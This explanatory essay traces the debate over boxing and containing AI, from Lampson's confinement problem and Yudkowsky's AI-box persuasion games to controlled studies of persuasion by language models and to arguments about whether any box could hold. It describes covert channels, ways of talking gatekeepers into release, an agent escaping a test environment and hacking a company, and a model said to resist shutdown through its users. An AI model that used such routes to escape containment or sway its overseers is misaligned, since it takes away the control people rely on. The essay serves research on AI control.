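# Boxing, containment and control of AI: the safety community's debate from the first mailing lists to language models

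## What boxing an AI means, and who argued about it

Boxing an AI means isolating it so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, watched channel. In the standard picture, the AI runs on a computer with no network connection, and one person types questions at a text terminal and reads the answers. People who worried about advanced AI argued over this arrangement on mailing lists in the early 2000s, long before any AI was capable enough to need it. They were thinking of superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every field. Boxing seemed to many newcomers like the obvious precaution.

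By 2002 the proposal was familiar enough for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, to write it up as a stock dialogue. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers, so that the AI "couldn't get out until we were convinced it was safe". The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a person, but that a much smarter one would talk its keepers into letting it out. Much of the later argument is already in that exchange, but neither speaker asks what the sealed machine would be useful for, or whether its owners would want to seal it.

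### The terms

Boxing an AI means locking it in and limiting its communication with the outside, so that people who don't trust it can still consult it. A bank could do the same with a gifted safe-breaker whose advice it needed, by locking her in a room, passing questions through a slot in the door and posting a guard outside. The guard is the equivalent of the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and could let it out. The walls, the lock and the guard's standing orders are the equivalent of containment, or confinement, which is the engineering side of boxing and covers the hardware, software and rules meant to keep an AI in.

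The bank could also take away her tools, telephone and money, so that she can do little harm whatever she intends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls all such limits on what an AI can do "capability control", and the locked room is one example. Or the bank could find an equally gifted colleague who has no wish to rob it, and so wouldn't need locks. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI's aims the ones its makers intend, so that, like this colleague, it doesn't have to be restrained. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the same distinction between restricting what an AI can do and restricting what it wants to do.

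The bank in the analogy has an easier problem than people trying to contain an AI, for two reasons. A bank can check a colleague's references, whereas good behaviour under observation proves little about an AI that has reason to behave well when watched. The bank's guard is also at least as clever as the safe-breaker, which may not be true of the people guarding an AI.

Writers have also wanted boxes for different purposes. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a place to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Their container has to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and ensure that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that actually ran. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, offered a protocol that might delay harm while people benefited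 from the machine. The argument that a superintelligence would eventually get out is a strong objection to permanent confinement, which hardly anyone in this literature promised, but a much weaker objection to a test chamber for systems of about human ability.

Older writers used "control problem" for the whole subject, including alignment. Since about 2023, "AI control" has referred more narrowly to research on using capable AIs safely even if they are misaligned.

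### Three questions

LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the forum's reference page on the topic, splits the problem into two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Some people did not find these challenges daunting, and Grace (2014) collected several of their views in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simple ways of turning the machine off, even by shutting down the power station that feeds it. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, as they do with other software. Babcock and colleagues reply that an off-switch works only as long as the system does not understand its situation well enough to plan around it. They add that finding out whether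 a system is safe to test requires testing it, which may itself be unsafe.

A boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, as Grace notes in summarising Bostrom, and each interaction gives it a chance to escape. Babcock and colleagues give the extreme case of an AI that may only answer a few multiple-choice questions. It would struggle to talk its way out, but it would also do very little work, and its makers would find it hard to study or improve. They sort containment measures by how much they hinder development or limit the AI's usefulness. Light measures burden developers no more than an extra software library would, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the work or the usefulness of the result. They think most of the existing proposals are heavy. Grace also worries that boxing might only hold back a superintelligence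 until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained one that overtakes it. She allows that this could be too pessimistic, since a boxed AI might help its makers reach a more stable situation first.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that confinement assumes developers want to confine their AI, and listed reasons they might not. A company could gain from putting a capable AI in charge, or lose to a rival that had done so. Developers might come to think that their AI deserved freedom, or feel sure, rightly or wrongly, that it was safe. Someone close to death might release a dangerous AI in the hope that it could save them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added criminal and terrorist motives.

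Sotala's evidence for the commercial motive came from algorithmic trading, where firms trusted software with enormous sums even though Knight Capital had lost $440 million to a glitch in 2012. The example is suggestive, but a trading loss falls mostly on the firm that took the risk, and it is weak evidence of what people would do with a machine they believed could kill them. His other observation applies even if the AI's builders are careful. If managers act automatically on every recommendation a boxed AI makes, because its advice has always been good and following it protects them from blame, the AI is effectively running the company without ever leaving the box.

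A commenter in Grace's reading group, a political scientist, complained that the participants kept writing "we", as if all AI designers would behave in similar and benign ways. The complaint fits much of the early debate. Technically minded people focused on whether a box would hold and gave far less attention to whether anyone would adopt one. Yet a tighter box, though more likely to hold, gives people less reason to pay for it.

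### The confinement problem and the sealed laboratory

The containment problem predates the mailing lists. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, traces it to computer security and to Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly, which leaves the wrong output as evidence, or by passing the data to its owner, which the customer generally won't notice. The confinement problem is how to stop an arbitrary program from leaking data in this way.

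Lampson's examples of leaks range from obvious to hard to detect. A service with memory can keep the data and hand them over when its owner next calls it. It can also write them to a file that the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called a path like this last one, which nobody intended for carrying information, a covert channel.

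Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then stop the remaining leaks. Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed instead that a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or that are under the same confinement. The customer decides in advance what goes into the bill and into any covert channel, and the operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system possible, but he conceded that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

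The AI debate inherited the tradeoff between isolation and usefulness, and the worry about channels that nobody has listed. It also inherited Lampson's point that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" imposed when it runs. Alignment, by contrast, would have to be an intrinsic property of the AI.

Lampson's problem differs from AI boxing in one important way. His adversary is the program's owner, who waits outside for stolen data, and the customer has every reason to keep the program in. A boxed AI needs no outside accomplice, and the danger can come through the legitimate channel, in the answers that the gatekeeper is supposed to read. Lampson's rules do not cover a customer who reads the output and then decides to let the program out.

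In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, described a sealed laboratory in which a researcher could safely build anything. A later book chapter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, explains why this looked feasible by comparing a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to kilometres of wall around a person. Drexler also suggested confining machines smarter than people, so that others could study their output and use it safely. The two cases are less alike than they look, because a wall thick enough to contain a tiny device does not prevent an intelligent machine from persuading people through its output. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge rejected confinement in 1993, but in a July 2002 reply on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2002) still expected people to argue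 for a larger box consisting of a sealed lab.

### Where the argument took place

The Extropians list was a mailing list for people who hoped technology would lift the limits of human life. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) names Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg among its most influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s. SL4 was a smaller list for readers who were no longer shocked by the Extropians' topics. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised. The SL4 archive holds the threads about his first two box games, role-plays in which he played the AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates them to March and July 2002. Yudkowsky aimed the games at a view he described in another message that July (Yudkowsky, 2002), held by people who planned to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly.

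The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, employed Yudkowsky and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, supported academic research on the subject. Sandberg moved there, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions.

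LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, opened in 2009, and much of the informal argument moved there. Its page on boxing lists about ninety posts dated 2008 to 2025. About a quarter are from 2022, and only one is from 2016 or 2017, though the whole forum was quiet in those two years. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, opened in 2018.

The AI companies entered the debate last: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Some of their staff came from the same circles. Paul Christiano, who posted a scheme for a cryptographic box on LessWrong in 2010, later worked at OpenAI. With the companies' arrival, whether developers would use a box was no longer a hypothetical question. They built language models, AIs trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, and then agents, which take actions towards a goal over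 many steps. They also had to secure their own boxes. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about boxes is about how long that rise would take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is self-improvement. An AI that is good at programming improves its own design, and the improved version is even better at improving designs, so the gains compound. The argument for a slow takeoff is that progress also needs chips, experiments and money, which a more intelligent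 researcher would not get any sooner.

The meaning of these terms has since changed. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Such a takeoff could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale, so two people who both expect a "slow" takeoff may disagree by decades.

If takeoff is fast, a box built for a human-level system may have to hold a superintelligence within a week, and nobody will be able to learn from the first failure. John Danaher, summarising Bostrom for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, concluded that any safeguard must be in place before superintelligence arrives, because constraining it afterwards may be impossible. For much the same reason, Babcock and colleagues required a container to stay secure even if the AI is significantly more intelligent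 than its makers anticipated.

In a slow takeoff, AIs spend a long time capable enough to do valuable work but not capable enough to defeat every safeguard, and engineers can find and fix flaws in the containment. This strengthens the case for boxing on the first two questions but weakens it on adoption, because companies would spend the same period competing to sell AI that is useful and not obviously dangerous. Sotala expected the pressure to hand decisions to AIs to begin while they were still narrow and to grow as they became more general. Someone who comes to expect a slow takeoff may therefore become more confident that a box would work but less confident that anyone will build one.

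### Timeline

- 1973: Butler Lampson names the confinement problem in computer security.
- 1986: Eric Drexler proposes sealed laboratories, and confinement for machines smarter than people.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge argues that confinement is impractical in principle.
- 2002: Eliezer Yudkowsky plays the first two AI-box games.
- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a "leakproof" singularity, with AI confined to a virtual world.
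- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom publish their analysis of oracles.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings capability control to a wide readership.
- 2016: James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy set out requirements for an AGI container.
- 2021: OpenAI presents WebGPT, a language model that searches the web.
- 2023: The research group ARC tests whether GPT-4 can escape human control, and it fails to.
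- 2026: An OpenAI agent leaves its test environment and hacks the AI company Hugging Face.

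## The AI-box experiment: can a guard be persuaded to open the box?

A boxed AI does not need a technical means of escape if it can persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. Yudkowsky's 2002 games tested only persuasion.

### The claim and the denial

According to the rules Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game, the experiment tests the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". On the mailing lists, a transhuman mind meant one that thinks faster and better than any person. Yudkowsky called the claim very strong and contrasted it with an equally strong denial from people who wanted to box an AI. They told him they could not imagine anything even a transhuman mind could say that would make them release it, because they could always just say no.

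People who deny that they could be persuaded go from "I can't think of an argument that would move me" to "there isn't one." Yudkowsky thought this was a bad inference. Failing to think of a persuasive argument is weak evidence that a better mind would fail too.

Yudkowsky had to play the AI with only human abilities, which made the test one-sided. If a human player talked his way out, a far more capable mind could presumably do the same, so a win could discredit the denial that an AI could persuade a guard. But no number of defeats would have discredited Yudkowsky's claim, because a human player's failure would reveal little about what a superintelligence could do.

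### The rules

The first two games had only two fixed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky later published a much longer protocol. It requires the gatekeeper to keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but allows any form of resistance, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules.

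Several other rules favour the AI. The AI's player decides how the imaginary AI came to exist and what the gatekeeper's tests of it find. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee. Yudkowsky did not aim for a fair game. He wrote that if one side had no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer to the question.

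The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because readers would say "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing themselves immune. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). The protocol also mentions embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, since one player may have used trickery and the other may have been obstinate.

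### The games

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, and Yudkowsky would have owed him $10 for keeping the AI in the box. David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July, for $20. Both let the AI out. The minimum was two hours, but McFadzean's game lasted about four, according to Yudkowsky.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could beat them. They seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

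Justin Corwin, another player from the same circles, ran by far the largest series. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, he played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them. The forum gives no exact count. One commenter there, apparently thinking of the same series, recalled that everyone had released the AI except a woman who considered artificial intelligence immoral. That would mean 25 releases in 26 games, but the commenter warned that their memory was unreliable.

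A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. Later that year, Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, first as the gatekeeper and then as the AI, when a gatekeeper called SoundLogic gave in. Tuxedage had tightened the rules to stop gatekeepers from ignoring the messages or doing something else during the game. When asked afterwards whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic thought about it and said no.

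That September Tuxedage lost twice more, to a player called Alexei and to one who stayed anonymous. Both had paid $300 to play. Alexei had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2% and the anonymous player had put it at less than 1%, while Tuxedage had put it at 90% against Alexei and 85% against the other. Both gatekeepers were still impressed, and thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether they were exaggerating to justify the money they had spent. After one more win, Tuxedage reported a record of three wins and three losses. This seems to include the win as gatekeeper, which would mean that Tuxedage was let out in two of five games as the AI.

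In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had at first dismissed the idea because losing seemed impossible, but gave in after about four hours. No money was at stake. The players kept the conversation private because that was the default rule. Datawitch still supported the rule afterwards, having written many things that did not belong on a public forum, and thought the game would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience.

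### The inference, premise by premise

The argument that people have drawn from these games against boxing runs roughly as follows.

1. Some gatekeepers who felt sure that nobody could persuade them have released a human player after a few hours of text conversation.
2. A superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as those players.
3. A real gatekeeper would be about as easy to persuade as the volunteers were.
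4. The box opens whenever that gatekeeper decides to open it.
5. So a superintelligence would probably talk its way out.

Yudkowsky wrote on the mailing list in July 2002 that he wanted to show that people who could not imagine being convinced were wrong about themselves. If the reports are true, the first premise is enough to show this. A guard who says "nobody could persuade me" and then releases the AI has been proved wrong. Even a single release also weakens the same claim from anyone else, because Russell and McFadzean had the same grounds for making it. Alexei, who won, drew this lesson too, and called the failure to think of an argument "a terrible method" of estimating how likely one is to be persuaded.

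The word "probably" in the conclusion depends on how often the AI player wins, which can be estimated only roughly from these games. Yudkowsky won three of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his true success rate. Pooling his games with Tuxedage's gives five wins in ten and an interval of 19% to 81%, but this assumes that the two players were equally good and their gatekeepers equally stubborn. Yudkowsky won both games against people who denied that any AI could persuade them and one of three against people who were only curious, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance.

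The published games are also a skewed sample, because a gatekeeper who simply refuses for two hours has little to report. Under Datawitch's post, one commenter who had won as gatekeeper without reporting it wondered how many others had done the same, and another recalled an easy win against a friend in about 2015. In 2013 Tuxedage believed that AI players had won only a handful of the many games people had tried.

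Even if gatekeepers rarely gave in, a box would not necessarily be safe. If an AI had a 5% chance of persuading its gatekeeper in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, it would have a 92% chance of getting out within fifty. Real conversations are not independent, since someone who has refused forty times will probably refuse again. Still, Datawitch gave in after four hours as gatekeeper, and imagined doing the job in eight-hour shifts every day.

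### Would a real gatekeeper behave like a player?

Most of the objections concern the third premise. Yudkowsky played his first games only with people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. This was reasonable for his purpose, because they were the people proposing to act as guards. But readers of a futurist mailing list were also unusually willing to follow strange arguments, and one LessWrong commenter suspected that the forum's members were losing because they took arguments too seriously. A laboratory could pick less pliable gatekeepers and train them. Corwin's series partly answers the objection, since he approached his subjects, but there is no public record of how he chose them or what they had at stake.

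The players also knew that nothing would happen if they opened the box. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, raised this within days of the first announcement. He asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they had wanted to keep the AI in. He suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

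Datawitch answered that the game is easier for the gatekeeper in other ways, since the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours and the opponent is not superintelligent. These are fair points, but nobody can measure how far they offset the objection. Commenters on the 2024 game tried to settle the matter with bets. One offered to play gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. Those odds would favor any AI player with more than about a one in eleven chance of winning, but the commenter predicted that nobody would accept. A large bet doesn't quite reproduce the real situation either. It gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI, whereas a real gatekeeper might also have good reasons to open the box.

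*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky, if he were in jail, would be very unlikely to talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours, and doubts the results of the games for that reason. But a prison guard has no right to release anyone and would face prosecution for doing it. Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper both the power and the right to release the AI, so the role is closer to a parole board's. Developers who plan to keep an AI boxed until it convinces them that it is friendly have put themselves in the same position. The comparison with prisons is therefore a good argument for taking the decision away from whoever talks to the AI, but a weaker one for doubting that Russell and McFadzean gave in.

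That also bears on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky listed variants in which the AI has to persuade a whole committee, or in which gatekeepers can report on one another, but he said he did not have time to try them and left them to others. A committee would help most if its members had different weaknesses and heard the AI separately. If one argument could convince all of them, three gatekeepers would be little better than one. The rule that lets the AI player skip ahead a week removes another ordinary safeguard, time to reconsider, and SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that this safeguard might matter.

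Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check even the first premise. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, noted that in both of the first two games a gatekeeper who had thought a release unlikely let the AI out, and outsiders learned nothing about the conversation. On the mailing list, Michael Wiik asked what would happen if the AI player lied, beginning with his agreement to the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper announces the release, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent would itself show something. The LessWrong post *About the AI Box Experiment* objects that a game establishes only that one person got another to post a message, perhaps by real threats. The protocol forbids such threats, and Yudkowsky said he had kept to it, but only the players know whether he did.

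A commenter on the 2024 game pointed out that the secrecy could also hide collusion. A gatekeeper might take a bribe to report a release, or might report one to convince other people that an AI could get out. Another commenter suggested letting a trusted third party read the conversation and answer a few questions about it. Tuxedage had done something similar in 2013, when outside readers, including Alexei, read the logs of two games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Tuxedage's games are therefore the best attested, and the AI lost most of them.

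Some people wanted the transcripts so that they could prepare defences. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a contributor called Arenamontanus compared this to chimpanzees building a trap for humans and testing it by checking that no chimpanzee could find the way out. The chimpanzees would learn something, because the two species share some limitations, but much less than they needed to know.

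Yudkowsky conceded in the protocol that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", even though he sometimes called the game an experiment. Babcock and colleagues were less careful in 2016, when they cited the games as a result that others had replicated and, in that passage, mentioned only the wins. They inferred that developers should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. The advice may be sound, but it depends mostly on a premise about how persuasive an AI could be. They had no direct evidence for that premise, because no AI in 2016 could hold a persuasive conversation.

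### Lemoine and the users of GPT-4o

By 2022 language models could converse well enough to win over at least one person. Google had assigned an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. After months of talking to it, he concluded that it was sentient. He argued its case to Google's managers, published edited conversations with it and invited a lawyer to his house to talk to it. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave and fired him in July 2022 for breaking its data-security policies. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, cites the BBC's report of the firing.

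Nobody had trained LaMDA to seek its release, and it was far less capable than the minds Yudkowsky had in view. Yet Lemoine, a Google insider, became its advocate and lost his job over it, even though he was not playing a game whose rules required him to listen. He did not release anything, and the managers who could have acted on his arguments did not accept them. Many other Google employees had talked to LaMDA without drawing his conclusion. The affair suggests that when a box has many gatekeepers, the most sympathetic one matters more than the average one, and that it is safer if no single gatekeeper can open the box.

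In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a successor, then restored it for paying subscribers after users who were attached to the old model protested. *abramdemski's Shortform*, on LessWrong, described this as a real case of a model resisting shutdown through people it had brainwashed. The episode doesn't show that GPT-4o intended this, since customers have also campaigned for the return of other discontinued products, such as soft drinks. But customers can pressure a company into restoring a model whether or not the model planned it, and the 2002 rules did not include a public that could pressure the gatekeeper.

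### Measured persuasion

Researchers have since measured persuasion by language models in controlled experiments, with transcripts and comparison groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and humans across the early studies, whose results varied widely. Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. Some individual studies had found that models were more persuasive than humans. In a study of 900 participants by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than human debaters without that information, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were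 also more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

In the old debate, people expected persuasive power to come with intelligence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 participants and found that model size and personal information about participants mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the models. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%, but the same methods made the models' statements less accurate. Persuasiveness therefore depends partly on developers' choices. This holds only for current and near-future models, and a much more intelligent system might still be persuasive without such training.

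The strongest evidence for the second premise is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a statement about British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

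In the fourth experiment the AI competed with professional fundraisers to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results make the second premise much more plausible than it was in 2002, because publicly available models far short of superintelligence now beat expert humans at persuasion by text. They are less informative about gatekeepers, because nobody had told the participants to hold a position or warned them that their partner might be a dangerous AI. Shifting an opinion by a dozen points on a scale is also very different from getting someone to break a firm commitment. The participants closest to gatekeepers were those who initially opposed the statement. Of these, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the statement, against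 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked participants to sign real petitions, and in the larger of two experiments the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the added signatures came mainly from people who did. If this carries over to boxes, the gatekeeper to worry about is someone like Lemoine, who already partly wants to open the box. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and none of these experiments involved an action that the participant had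 a duty not to take.

The effects on opinion also faded. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months after the conversation. This helps little if the gatekeeper can open the box during the conversation. A compulsory delay before the box can be opened would help if persuasion wore off within days, but the follow-up came too late to measure that.

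The same team also tried to close the gap between the AI and the debaters. They gave the debaters eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

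The 2002 argument assumes a text-only terminal with no limit on how much the AI can write. This result suggests that such a limit would make the AI somewhat less persuasive. It would not make a gatekeeper safe, because the coached debaters were persuasive too. It would also make the AI less useful, since participants who talked to the slowed AI rated what they had learned from the conversation about 12 points lower.

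## Could any box hold? The arguments and the designs

Yudkowsky's games tested a volunteer at a text terminal. A laboratory could improve on this by using several guards, a narrower channel and stronger software, or by building an AI that knows nothing about people. Critics have argued since 1993 that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

### A prisoner who thinks faster than the guards

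In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge answered Drexler's proposal by calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time the captives could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

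The argument assumes little about the prisoner's intelligence, since the prisoner thinks faster than a person but no better. It also assumes that the masters act on some of the prisoner's advice, since otherwise they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. The prisoner has far longer to prepare each piece of advice than the masters have to check it, so they eventually follow advice whose consequences only the prisoner has thought through.

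Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, and he doubted that speed alone could make up the difference. He gave the example of a dog's mind, which might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years.

At a million to one, the prisoner lives through a year in 32 seconds of the masters' time. If a master takes a minute to read a message and answer it, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the answer. In an hour of conversation, it lives through more than a century and receives sixty replies. It has ample time to plan, but it learns about the masters only at their pace and has nobody else to test a ploy on. The masters also own the computer, so if they worry about a prisoner with centuries to plan, they can run it more slowly, though it will then do less work.

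Vinge's essay suggests why they might not. He also considered building safety rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. The same applies to a machine its owners have deliberately slowed down.

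### How much could it infer from very little?

A fast AI in a box still depends on its keepers for information, so they might hope to stay safe by giving it very little. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues against this hope. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second. Each change carries one bit, and after about six weeks people have received some four million bits, or half a megabyte. They work out that the bits form a picture of a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists deduce how objects in that space move.

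The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation, which puts Yudkowsky's readers in the position of the boxed AI. Humanity pretends to be stupid, learns the aliens' psychology, persuades them to grant access to their internet and gains the means to act in their world. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, counting from the first conversation.

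Yudkowsky agreed with people who told him that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but twenty perfectly informative bits would pick out one possibility in a million. The formal ideal, Solomonoff induction, considers every hypothesis that a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. It would need infinite computing power, but Yudkowsky used it to show how far human reasoning falls short of the limit. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

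In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), the computational physicist titotal disputed the claim that an AI could work out the theory from video of a falling apple. In Newton's theory masses attract each other, but two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly approaching. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as a neighbouring apple attracts it. To conclude that mass causes the fall, the AI would have to postulate an enormous unseen object below the picture, when it could more simply suppose that things accelerate downwards. More video would soon stop helping, since a twenty-first frame adds almost no information to the first twenty. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that excluded everything else to measure the attraction between masses. titotal then revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer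 graphics, made by software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* replied that Einstein's theory might look as simple as Newton's to a mind with long practice in curved geometry. titotal answered that this might be so for someone who already knew the physics Einstein knew, but not for a mind that had only three pictures. The commenter declined to defend the three-picture case and thought it irrelevant to anything that mattered.

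For boxing they are close to irrelevant. A boxed AI needs to understand its keepers much more than it needs to understand gravity, and in most proposed boxes it talks to them, so it can learn far more about them than it could learn about physics from a falling apple. titotal also granted that no real AI would be so short of data. But the physicist's general point, that thought cannot replace the right observations, carries over to boxing. It also fits Yudkowsky's plot, in which two theories survive the first picture, the second picture fits only one of them, and the third forces a major revision of that one. A prisoner with several theories about its guards would likewise have to try one out on them, and a failed attempt could give it away. The humans in the story never run much risk of this, because the aliens are too dull to suspect anything and the humans think about sixty billion times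 faster, far more than Vinge's factor of a million.

### The leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to design a box that would deny the AI information about its keepers. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk he gave that October, lists his rules, which were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slow. People would watch the simulation, but its inhabitants could not tell how the watchers reacted. The singularity in the title is the runaway growth of machine intelligence, which Chalmers wanted to happen inside the simulation.

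By 2010, when the talk had become a paper, Chalmers thought the ideal unattainable. He reasoned as follows.

1. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow, and at the least they have to observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out of the simulated world.
3. The AI's makers will keep some means of giving it wider access to the real world, because many of its benefits depend on that access.
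4. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could behave in such a way that the people watching would decide to grant the access.
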